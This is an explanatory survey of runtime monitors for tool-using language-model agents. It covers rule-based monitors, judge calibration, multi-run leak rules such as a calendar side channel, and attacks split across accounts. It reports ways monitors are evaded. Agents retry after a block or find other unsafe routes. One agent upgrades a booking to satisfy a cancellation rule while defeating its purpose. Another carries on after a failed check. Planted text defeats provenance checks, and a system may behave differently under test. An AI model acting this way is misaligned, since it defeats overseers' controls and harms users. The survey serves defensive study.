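A language-model agent acts on the world by calling tools, such as "send email" or "cancel order", which are programs with named inputs. A history-based monitor sits between the model and its tools. It records every call as an event, with the tool's name, the inputs and, once the tool has run, the result. When the model proposes another call, the monitor adds it provisionally to the record and checks whether the longer record would break a rule. It can then allow, block or replace the call.

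### One rule, call by call

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, built a monitor of this kind and tested it on customer-service and office tasks. In one test, the agent works for an airline that forbids cancelling a reservation once the customer has flown any part of it. A tool called No-Flown returns "true" if the customer hasn't flown yet. The rule is:

for every call to Cancel, the record contains an earlier call to No-Flown with the same reservation number and the result "true".

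Suppose a customer wants to cancel reservation RES123. The agent first looks up the reservation, which the monitor allows because no rule restricts lookups. When the agent then calls Cancel, the monitor searches the record for a No-Flown call with the number RES123. It finds none, so it blocks the cancellation and returns a message that names the missing check. The agent calls No-Flown, gets "true", and calls Cancel again. The record now contains the matching call, so the monitor allows the cancellation.

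The condition on the reservation number prevents a check on one reservation from allowing the cancellation of another, and the condition on the result prevents the agent from cancelling after No-Flown has returned "false".

The monitor only has to search a list of past calls, which takes almost no time compared with running the model. Because the rule is a safety property and the monitor controls the call that would break it, it can exclude violations exactly. This assumes that every cancellation goes through the Cancel tool and that No-Flown returns correct answers.

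Some of Soteria's rules are liveness properties, such as a requirement to read a file back after writing it. The monitor can check these only at the end of the task, so Soteria also has the language model write a plan before any tool runs. The plan is a small program with branches, such as "cancel if the booking is at most 24 hours old, otherwise refuse". A verifier follows every branch to check that each call has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every complete path obeys the rules. A plan that cancels without calling No-Flown fails, and the model gets up to eight more attempts to repair it. The agent may still depart from the plan during the run, but the monitor checks each call.

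He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models and recorded no violations. The design made this result almost certain, because they counted violations using the same formulas that the monitor enforces. They also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. The effect on task success is more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of tasks completed without a violation rose from 52% to 88% for airline tasks and from 46.5% to 90.4% for retail tasks. Without a plan, the retail agent often gathered all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human instead of making the change.

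On a third set of tasks, involving files, documents and command lines, success rose from 11.6% to 18.6%. But counting runs that broke the rules, the unguarded agent finished 30.2% of these tasks, so enforcing the rules left fewer tasks finished. The advantage over other monitors may also be small for weaker models. In five repeated runs on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning attempts, Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec, a simpler rule-based monitor, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

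Most of the added delay comes from planning, which took a median of 2.7 seconds per conversation turn with Opus. The cost of an average airline task rose from about $0.32 to $0.80.

One unguarded run shows how an agent can satisfy a rule but defeat its purpose. A customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The airline's policy does not permit this, yet the benchmark gave the agent full credit. Requiring a No-Flown check would not prevent the upgrade. Soteria's eligibility formula accepts any business-class reservation, including one that has just been upgraded. Preventing an upgrade followed by a cancellation would require another rule.

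### Rules that follow a value

Skills often include written instructions, such as "validate intermediate results before using them". Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, turn these instructions into rules that a monitor can check. A rule can't always name a fixed file or result, because these differ from run to run. VIGIL's language therefore has variables that link two events:

use(x) is allowed only after validate(x).

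The same x must appear in both places. In an office, such a rule could require the assistant to verify any bank account before paying into it.

Li and colleagues illustrate the rule with video analysis for a self-driving car. One skill estimates how the car's camera has moved, and another uses that estimate to pick out moving objects. In one recorded run, each call looked correct and the final result passed its format check, but the agent had never validated the estimate that the result depended on.

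VIGIL writes the record as logical facts: event 3 produced M, event 5 used M, and event 3 came before event 5. The rule requires that some event before event 5 validated M. VIGIL treats the record as complete, so it counts M as unvalidated if no validation appears there. A solver, which tests whether logical statements can all be true together, then finds a contradiction, and VIGIL can trace it to event 5, the call to block.

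Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 contained a violation. It caught 69 violations and raised false alarms on 8 of the 80 harmless runs. AgentSpec caught 34 and raised 12 false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, which read each whole run and judged it without formal rules, caught 48 and raised 5 false alarms.

VIGIL's reported errors arose outside the solver. In one missed violation, the agent ran a script that created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file. The policy required a check between these steps, but the record contained only the call to the script. In one false alarm, the language model that translates instructions into rules had dropped the word "bulk" from a restriction on bulk calendar changes, so VIGIL flagged a change to a single appointment.

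Processing a run took 4.38 seconds on average. Translation took 4.05 seconds of this and the solver 0.27, so a company could save most of the time by translating each skill's instructions once and reusing the rules.

Li and colleagues also ran published collections of skills 216 times. VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34. In one case, a skill from the software company Databricks required the agent to stop if a certain program was missing or out of date. The version check failed, but the agent carried on. The runs used harmless stand-ins for external programs, so they show which calls VIGIL would have blocked but not what the agents would have done next.

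### Other rule languages

Agent-C, ContrAgent and ToolGuardian also check agents against explicit rules, but they differ in what a rule can express and when the check happens.

| System | Form of the rules | When it checks | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soteria | logical formulas about past calls, their inputs and results | before the run and before each call | correct formulas and truthful tools |
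| VIGIL | patterns of events, linked by order and shared values | before each call, and at the end for outstanding duties | a complete record and a correct translation |
| Agent-C | temporal constraints | while the model is writing the call | control over the model's choice of tokens |
| ContrAgent | temporal logic with counters | before each call, when results arrive, and at the end | facts readable from calls, results and context |
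| ToolGuardian | logic-programming rules about what tools can do | before a company admits a tool, and before each call | an accurate description of the tool's behaviour |

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) explains that Agent-C consults a solver at each call and needs control over individual tokens. This makes it similar to a token mask, and a company can't use it with a commercial model that doesn't offer that control.

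Xiao and colleagues' ContrAgent works outside the model. Each of its contracts combines an assumption about the environment with a guarantee about the agent. A contract might assume that a payment service provides valid authorisation data, and guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If a refund goes wrong, the company can find out whether the agent or the payment service failed. The monitor updates each contract after every call instead of rereading the whole record, so the check doesn't slow down as the run gets longer.

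The evaluation of ContrAgent used Gemini 2.5 Flash and covered seven areas of customer service, with 40 tasks in each. Some tasks were permitted and others required a refusal.

| Method | Success on permitted tasks | Correct blocking on forbidden tasks | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | none |
| Rules in the model's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
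| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

ContrAgent prevented nearly all forbidden actions and barely reduced task success, while the other methods also stopped many permitted tasks. With a smaller Gemini model, written instructions blocked correctly only 45% of the time, but ContrAgent stayed at 98% because its verdicts don't depend on the agent's model.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) also examines a tool before the agent may use it. It collects evidence from the tool's description, system calls, test runs and source code, and turns it into facts. One example rule rejects a tool that can both run shell commands and access the network. During a task, ToolGuardian can also block a call because of what an earlier tool did. For example, it can block network access after the agent has read sensitive data. SkillReact, by contrast, compared capabilities without considering a particular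 task.

With its best combination of evidence, ToolGuardian correctly classified 14 of 16 tools, 8 of which were malicious. It also judged all 20 test scenarios for individual calls and workflows correctly, but so did a hand-written scoring program and a language model when given the same facts and complete rules. Results became much worse when Ravindran and Deochake removed the rules about combinations, so the content of the rules seems to have mattered more than the language they were written in.

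### What the test records leave out

A test of memory needs cases in which earlier actions affect whether a later one is a violation. *VIGIL* reports that its system's lead over AgentSpec almost disappeared on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether text planted in emails or web pages can hijack an agent. VIGIL caught 298 of 300 violations and AgentSpec caught 290. Li and colleagues say this is because most violations in AgentDojo are visible in a single call.

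Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, studied this problem with MonPoly, an existing monitor whose rules can refer to data and time limits. They ran no agents, but replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks built from tool calls that each look harmless alone. Their five general rules required earlier approval for risky actions: deleting things, switching off protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or controlling devices.

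In one STAC record, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, asks for confirmation and deletes the entry. MonPoly raises no alarm because the confirmation comes before the deletion. In another, the agent sends data out without approval, and MonPoly raises an alarm.

The AgentDojo records contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every action that the researchers' keyword patterns classed as risky, just as a simple keyword list would have. They flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs (36 of 123). In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, since legitimate banking also involves moving money.

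The records never include timestamps either, so a rule such as "approval within the last 24 hours" can't be tested on them. They also mostly leave out changes of state. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields that future benchmarks should record.

Rules about the origin of a value separated attacks from harmless runs better. For example, a monitor can check whether the account that receives a payment appeared earlier in the record. However, an attacker may be able to add text to the record, and a single planted line defeated a simple version of this check in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by requiring the value to come from the specific lookup that should supply it, without adding false alarms or reducing detection.

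A monitor can therefore score well on these benchmarks without using its memory. Most of the relevant history was missing, so the low scores of the general rules don't show that history is useless.

### Safe actions and finished tasks

A company wants its agent to finish the task as well as obey the rules. In their August 2026 survey, Dantas and colleagues therefore emphasise the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. They describe a study of customer-service agents in which a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

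Small risks add up, as they did with the probabilistic shield. If an agent attempts ten unsafe actions during a task, and the filter independently catches each with probability 0.94, at least one gets through in about 46% of runs. In the remaining runs, the agent still has to find a permitted way to finish the task.

The 5% figure comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues call for independent replication. The results for Soteria and ContrAgent suggest that such a large gap is avoidable, at least when the rules are explicit. Both systems tell the agent why an action was blocked, and Soteria also has a plan to return to. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) also reports that, in simulated missions, a planner without access to the rules still reached a permitted outcome four times out of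 five after the monitor refused an action.

The safe success rate also depends on which rules count. Xiao and colleagues replayed customer-service runs by Claude 3.7 and checked whether it could complete a task four times in a row. It did so for 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the area, but for each of those tasks it broke a rule in at least one of the four attempts. In 97% to 99% of the runs that reached the right result, the agent violated the written policy by writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which few companies would consider as serious as a wrongful refund.

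### Rules that need a judge

The airline's monitor can look up everything its rule mentions, but other rules depend on what a text means. Ray gives the example of an assistant that must never email personal information to anyone outside an approved list. A program can look up the recipient, but not whether a sentence contains personal information. Usually, a model scores the message for this, and the monitor blocks the message if the score reaches a threshold. Deciding whether a planned action "is harmful" raises the same problem.

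A judge can miss a violation or raise a false alarm. Suppose it sorts messages into four levels of suspicion. Of the messages that contain personal information, it rates 2% low, 8% medium, 20% high and 70% very high. Of the harmless messages, it rates 80% low, 14% medium, 5% high and 1% very high. The company can choose the level at which blocking starts:

| Messages blocked | Violations missed | Harmless messages blocked |
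|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 0% |
| very high only | 30% | 1% |
| high and above | 10% | 6% |
| medium and above | 2% | 20% |
| all | 0% | 100% |

These points lie on a trade-off curve, and the company can reach the points in between by deciding some cases at random. If it blocks every message rated "high" or above and tosses a coin to decide whether to block each "medium" message, it misses 6% of violations and blocks 13% of harmless messages.

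Ray uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard statistical result, to identify the best possible curve of false alarms against misses for the information available. The best rule first blocks the messages whose scores are most common among violations relative to harmless messages. No other rule using the same information has fewer false alarms at the same miss rate. Extra information can improve the curve. For example, a judge that is also given the clients' names might recognise personal information more reliably.

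In this example, the filter catches every violation only if it blocks every message, so a useful filter can't achieve hard exclusion. Because violations are usually rare, even a low false-alarm percentage can mean many blocked harmless messages. If the assistant writes 1,000 messages a day and ten contain personal information, blocking at "high" and above misses one violation a day on average and stops about 59 harmless messages.

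### Calibration and its conditions

A company can use examples to choose a threshold with a known limit on misses. Ray applies conformal calibration, a statistical method that works without assuming any particular distribution of scores. In its standard form, the company collects n messages that are known to violate the rule, scores them, and sets the threshold at the kth lowest score. If the next violating message comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The monitor misses it only if it takes one of the k lowest places, so

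probability of a miss ≤ k / (n + 1).

With 99 examples and the fifth-lowest score as the threshold, the limit on misses is 5%. With 18 examples, even the lowest score gives a limit of 1/19, or about 5.3%, so if the company insists on 5%, it has to block everything. Ray notes that a calibrated guarantee may be met this way, since it limits only misses, not false alarms.

The guarantee requires the violating examples and the violating messages in use to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This condition fails if the company calibrates on obvious leaks and the assistant later produces subtle ones. It also fails if an attacker rewrites messages so that the judge gives them lower scores. Ray shows that protecting against such rewriting needs an extra safety margin, even if the attacker can make only limited changes to the text.

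The limit is also an average over possible sets of examples, and it applies to each violation separately, not to a whole run.

Ray tested 23 judges on the same fixed set of items to study the drawbacks of calibration. Because an unusually hard set would affect all the judges, Ray used statistical methods for paired results instead of treating their scores as independent. A fixed set can't show how an agent responds when the monitor blocks it, so Ray separately reran agents with the monitor in place.

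### Blocking changes the next attempt

Suppose a monitor has a 5% chance of missing personal information each time an assistant tries to send it, independently of earlier attempts. An assistant that gives up when its first message is blocked leaks the information in 5% of cases. One that rewrites the message and tries again, up to five attempts in total, leaks it in 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of cases.

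Without a monitor, both assistants send the message on the first attempt, so their recorded runs are identical. A company that calibrates its judge on these records can't tell which risk it will face. Ray proves more generally that once blocking affects later proposals, neither the judge's scores nor records made without a monitor are always enough to determine the real trade-off. To calculate it, the company also needs a model of how the agent reacts to a block. For a small enough model, an optimisation program can then find the best blocking rule.

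Feedback can also make a system safer, as when the airline agent reads the monitor's message and runs the check it skipped. Repeated attempts don't weaken an exact rule. If the agent tries to cancel a reservation a thousand times without calling No-Flown, the monitor blocks every attempt.

### Narrow tasks and typed tools

Defenders of exact rules can reply that many tasks need few judged predicates. A typed tool accepts only inputs of a stated kind, such as a reservation number, an amount or a choice from a list, and a program can check these without interpreting any text. He et al. wrote 98 formulas for their three sets of tasks. Most concern the sequence of calls, matching numbers, permitted amounts and the status of an order. Writing them took a few hours for each set, including checking formulas that a language model had drafted.

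A company can also redesign a tool so that it doesn't need a judged rule. If the office assistant needs email only for payment reminders, the company can replace the free-text message with a template that has fields for the invoice number and the due date. The program fills in the rest, so the assistant has nowhere to write personal information. But the assistant also can't answer a client's unusual question.

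Where free text is necessary, ordinary lookups can reduce the number of messages the judge has to check. Ray's rule restricts only messages to people outside the approved list. If nine out of ten harmless messages go to approved recipients, the judge can skip them, and the 59 daily false alarms in the example fall to about six.

This approach suits airline cancellations better than open-ended assistance. Xiao and colleagues used ContrAgent to check 571 varied agent records for unsafe behaviour. It detected 87% of the unsafe records, and those it missed were unsafe because of what the text meant rather than the order or form of the calls. For the customer-service policies, they included only rules they could check from tool names, inputs and the order of calls, and left out those that needed facts from the company's database.

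Typed inputs can also be false. The retail policy in He and colleagues' tests allows a customer to cancel an order only if the reason is "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake". The monitor can ensure that the agent enters one of these reasons but can't determine whether the customer gave it.

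## Harms that no single run reveals

The airline's monitor needs only the record of the current conversation to decide whether a cancellation is allowed. Other rules concern how a system's runs differ. A monitor with access to only one run can't enforce these rules exactly. This limit is the first of the three premises behind Schneider's theorem.

### Rules about sets of runs

Suppose a company promises an average response time below one second. If the promise applies to each run, a monitor can check the runs one by one. If it applies to the average over all runs, a slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast, so no run can be judged by itself. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) use this example in *Hyperproperties* to introduce a class of rules they call hyperproperties.

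A system can be described as the set T of all traces it can produce. An ordinary rule is a set of allowed traces, and the system satisfies it if every trace in T is allowed. A hyperproperty is a set of allowed systems, so whether a system satisfies it depends on T as a whole.

The standard example is noninterference, which requires that what outsiders observe does not depend on secret inputs. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) defines it as the requirement that any two traces with the same public inputs have the same public outputs. A single trace cannot violate this rule, because a violation is a difference between the public outputs of two traces. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if every violation can be seen in finite prefixes of at most k traces. This form of noninterference is 2-safety, and an ordinary safety property is 1-safety.

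A filter that removes some of a system's traces cannot make the system violate a rule about single traces, but it can make it violate some hyperproperties. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so they reveal nothing. If a filter removes traces until the system always outputs the secret bit, the output reveals the secret. Similarly, suppose an office assistant offers free meeting times at random, and a filter blocks the times just after confidential interviews. A client who asks often enough could work out from the missing times when the interviews are.

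### The calendar assistant

In Pandey and colleagues' main example, a user asks an assistant to find a time for a team meeting. The assistant is allowed to reveal when the user is free, but not why the user is busy. In one run, a busy slot contains an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slots are free, but the busy slot contains a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11.

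Both offers are true and permitted. But if the assistant follows this pattern, a colleague who knows the pattern can infer the interview from the offer of slot 11.

For a trace t, let low(t) be the task and other public inputs, D(t) the list of free and busy slots, and α(t) the parts of the message that matter under the rule. These include the slots offered, any reason given and the recipient. The rule says that for any two traces t and t′ the assistant can produce,

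if low(t) = low(t′) and D(t) = D(t′), then α(t) = α(t′).

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that receives one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this rule. For any trace t, there could be a system that produces only t. That system obeys the rule, because t can only be compared with itself and α(t) = α(t), so an alarm on t would be false. Since t could be any trace, a monitor without false alarms can never raise an alarm.

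The theorem holds no matter how capable the monitor is or how much it records within the run. Even a monitor with the full calendar, including the interview, can't determine whether the assistant would have offered slot 11 anyway.

Never raising a false alarm is a strict condition, though, because it must hold for every system that could have produced the trace. Suppose the assistant's notes contain the sentence "offer slot 11 to signal the interview". A manager would reasonably investigate, but the assistant breaks the formal rule only if it would have made a different offer without the interview.

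The rule also matters only if the assistant can choose what to write. If it must always list every free slot in order, the free/busy list determines the message, and the rule can't be broken. Pandey and colleagues show that the rule is a genuine hyperproperty exactly when the free/busy list allows more than one message.

Many security tools label secret data and track where copies of it go, but that doesn't help here because the number 11 comes from the list of free slots, which the assistant may share. Pandey and colleagues also examined the published designs of six guards for language-model agents. The best designs covered seven of the researchers' eight classes of violation, but all six missed this class because none compared two runs. The researchers did not run the guards, but their theorem implies that no implementation could catch this class without raising false alarms or using a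 second run.

### Nine judges and two kinds of agent test

Pandey and colleagues then gave the calendar example to nine language models acting as judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote ten versions with different slots, hidden reasons and wording, and tested each version three times, for 30 cases per judge. The judges first assessed each action separately and later received both runs together.

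| What the judge received | Cases blocked or flagged, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The leaking runs, one action at a time | 0 for eight judges, 3 for Kimi-K2.6 |
| Harmless runs, one action at a time | 0 for seven judges, 2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1 for Kimi-K2.6 |
| An obvious violation, forwarding data to an outsider | 30 for all nine judges |
| Both leaking runs together | 30 for eight judges, 17 for Llama-4-Maverick |

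The judges blocked the obvious violation every time, so they were not approving everything. Their failure on the leaking runs is weak evidence about their ability, because no single action contained anything to find. Kimi's three blocks probably reflect general caution, since it also blocked a harmless case.

The experiment with paired runs did not include pairs of harmless runs, so we don't know how often the judges would have raised a false alarm. Llama's 17 out of 30 shows that a judge can have the necessary evidence and still miss the leak.

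The live calendar agent failed differently, because each of the 22 runs (out of 60) in which it broke its consent rule contained a complete violation. A guard with a running total could therefore prevent the harm without comparing runs.

Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three tasks to see whether a stronger model would leak data. In ten runs, a tool result contained a planted instruction to forward data to the wrong person, and Claude refused to follow it every time. In another ten, it stayed within a narrow limit on what it could share. When the researchers made that limit vague, it asked for clarification.

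The third task, with 80 runs, tested the calendar rule directly by keeping the free slots the same and changing only the hidden reason. The researchers required Claude to share slots in most runs, because a model that shared nothing would also appear not to leak. They found no leak. With 95% confidence, the failure rate per run is at most 3.7% for this task and 26% for each of the others. They could still have missed a slight change in how often Claude offers a particular slot.

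The first analysis of the 80 runs reported a leak. When the researchers read the raw messages, they found that Claude had offered identical slots under both conditions. Their program had counted a word that appeared more often in one condition because of a difference in phrasing. They withdrew the result because their rule counted only the slots and similar details as disclosure.

### Accepting false alarms

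One option is a stricter rule that a monitor can check within a single run, such as blocking all messages to colleagues once the assistant has read why the user is busy. This prevents the leak, but the assistant may need those reasons to decide which meetings the user could move.

A less restrictive rule would require the assistant to offer the earliest free slot. Runs with the same free slots would then produce the same offer, so the hidden reason could not affect it. The monitor would block slot 11 even if the assistant had chosen it to leave the user a lunch break. This may be a minor drawback for a simple scheduling tool, but few tasks have such an obvious fixed answer.

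The company might also accept a monitor that is right most of the time. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, uses a standard statistical bound to calculate how well such a monitor can do. Suppose a harmless assistant offers slot 11 in 30% of runs, and a leaking one offers it in 80% of the runs in which it leaks. A monitor that blocks slot 11 catches 80% of the leaks and lets through 70% of the harmless runs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two figures, is 75%. No monitor that receives one run can do better, because

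balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · TV.

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference, over all sets of traces, between a set's probability in harmless runs and its probability in leaking runs. Here it is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If harmless and leaking runs offer slot 11 equally often, TV is zero and the monitor can do no better than guess at random.

Real monitors can fall far short of this bound. Xu asked nine language models to detect replies that revealed another customer's data. In one condition, the leaked value was clearly the wrong kind, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program achieved 100%, but the models averaged 60.9%. Adding a sentence that asked whether the value was the right kind raised the average for seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%. So some leaks are visible in one run, and monitors can catch many of them with a better instruction. The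 instruction made no difference when the leaked value looked just like the customer's own data.

### Running the assistant once per secrecy level

Secure multi-execution, which Devriese and Piessens introduced in 2010, prevents the leak without having to detect it. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (Algehed and Flanagan, 2020) describes the technique as running the same program once for each level of secrecy. With two levels, the public run receives only public inputs and the secret run receives all inputs. The system keeps the public outputs of the public run and the secret outputs of the secret run.

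In the calendar case, one copy of the assistant receives only the free/busy list and writes the message to the team, while another receives the full calendar and updates the user's private notes. The message can't depend on the interview, because the copy that wrote it had no information about it. This holds for any network weights, so the company achieves hard exclusion of a leak that no single-run monitor can reliably detect.

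Algehed and Flanagan illustrate the method with a program that publicly outputs 1 if its secret input is 1 and 0 otherwise. Under multi-execution, the public run never receives the secret, so the public output is always 0.

If a program was already secure, removing the secret inputs doesn't change its public output, so the combined result matches that of the original program, provided both runs finish. Secure multi-execution therefore causes no false alarms. This is compatible with Pandey and colleagues' theorem because the method replaces the public output without ever having to decide whether a run is a violation.

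However, the two copies of a language-model agent may make different random choices, so the public copy might offer slot 11 to the team while the private copy reserves slot 10. The company could give the public copy's message to the private copy as an input, since public information is allowed to influence secret outputs. But Algehed and Flanagan analysed only programs that receive all their input at the start, and they expect further problems with programs that interact with their surroundings, as an agent does when it calls tools and waits for replies.

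The number of runs can also grow quickly. Suppose the assistant works for ten clients and must keep their secrets apart. Each group of clients whose data may appear together in a document needs its own level, and so its own run, and ten clients form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible groups, including the empty one. Algehed and Flanagan prove that this exponential growth is unavoidable for any method that guarantees noninterference, leaves secure programs unchanged and has no access to the program's code. They suspect that access to the code would not help in general. If the company knows that every document will go to a single client, it needs only one run per client.

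The public copy also can't use secret information for harmless purposes. If the user would move an ordinary meeting but not an interview, a copy that can't see why the user is busy can't offer the ordinary meeting's slot. Pandey and colleagues list this loss of usefulness and the extra run as drawbacks of the method.

### Comparing one run with another

A company can also look for leaks by comparing runs. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2023) describes a monitor that compares each new session with stored earlier ones. To test for noninterference, it looks for an earlier session with the same public inputs and checks whether the public outputs match.

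Stored sessions may not contain the comparison the monitor needs. If the user has only one interview, the record shows what the assistant offered that day, but not what it would have offered around an ordinary meeting in the same slot. Someone has to run the assistant again with only the reason changed. The monitor can then treat the two runs as one combined trace. Clarkson and Schneider prove that checking a k-safety rule on a system is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property on k copies of it running side by side.

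Asking a model to imagine the second run takes less work than doing it, but it didn't work in Xu's tests. Models that imagined how the system would have replied under different conditions had a balanced accuracy of 50.4%, about the same as guessing. The imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 65.8% with a real second run, and to 90.0% when the models were also given an explicit comparison rule.

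If the assistant chooses its offer partly at random, two runs can differ without any leak, so the auditor has to compare how often each offer occurs. Suppose the assistant offers slot 11 in 50% of runs with an ordinary meeting and 60% of runs with an interview. With 100 runs of each kind, the measured difference typically varies by about 7 percentage points by chance, so a 10-point difference is weak evidence of a leak. With 1,000 runs of each kind, the variation falls to about 2 points.

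Xu shows that detecting a difference of ε generally takes a number of runs proportional to 1/ε², so detecting half the difference takes four times as many. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of runs can determine whether a difference exists for every possible assistant, since the difference could always be smaller than the test can detect. An audit can therefore put a likely upper bound on the size of a leak but can't rule one out. A system that recognises the test might also behave differently during it.

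The auditor must also decide which parts of the outputs to compare. Xu tested a narrow comparison, limited to the requested piece of information, and a broad one that covered the whole reply:

| Comparison | Leaks caught in the requested information | Leaks caught in an incidental remark | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Broad | 100.0% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

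Neither is satisfactory if leaks can appear anywhere in a reply. The Claude audit involved the same choice. The researchers ignored phrasing to avoid a false alarm, so their test would miss an assistant that signalled interviews through its choice of words.

### Harm divided among sessions and accounts

Harm can also be spread over several actual runs. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that stores a secret in k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. The system must never output all k shares, even across different runs. If each run outputs one share, no single run breaks the rule.

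This is formally a k-safety hyperproperty, but it is much easier to enforce than the calendar rule. If the company merges the sessions into one record, the harm becomes an ordinary bad prefix, and the monitor can block the last share. Merging also works when one agent reads a confidential contract and another sends its contents to a client, or when someone asks for the two salary totals in different conversations. The calendar leak remains after merging because it depends on a comparison with a run that may never have happened.

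Merging requires the agents to record events in a compatible form. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends a common format for this purpose. Since such records can contain sensitive content, it also recommends redaction, limits on how long companies keep them, or summaries in place of full records. These precautions can conflict with enforcement. If the company deletes the record of a contract after a week, a monitor can't use it to block a message sent a month later, unless the company keeps at least a flag showing that the agent read the contract.

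The monitor also needs the merged record before it permits an action. Suppose two agents share a daily limit of €1,000 and have spent €400. If each proposes a €500 transfer at the same moment and the monitor checks both against the €400 total, it permits both, and spending reaches €1,400. The monitor has to reserve the first €500 before it checks the second transfer.

Finally, the company needs to know which sessions belong together. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studied people who spread a harmful task over separate, innocent-looking requests to a language model. It found that defences that track a user's requests over time show promise, but they assume each user has a stable account. If someone uses several accounts, each record may contain only part of the sequence. If the monitor merges too many accounts, unrelated people's requests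 can look like a single harmful plan.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that better analysis of requests can't always detect harm spread across several of them. The same requests might come from several unrelated people or from one person who combines the answers elsewhere. If the service's records are identical in both cases, any monitor that relies on them must treat both cases alike. The service would need other measures, such as reliable proof of identity, a cost for opening new accounts, or control over how people use the answers.

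A company can avoid most of this difficulty with its own agents by issuing their accounts and sending all their actions through one monitor. A public service has much less control over who opens an account, and it usually has no record of what users do with its answers.
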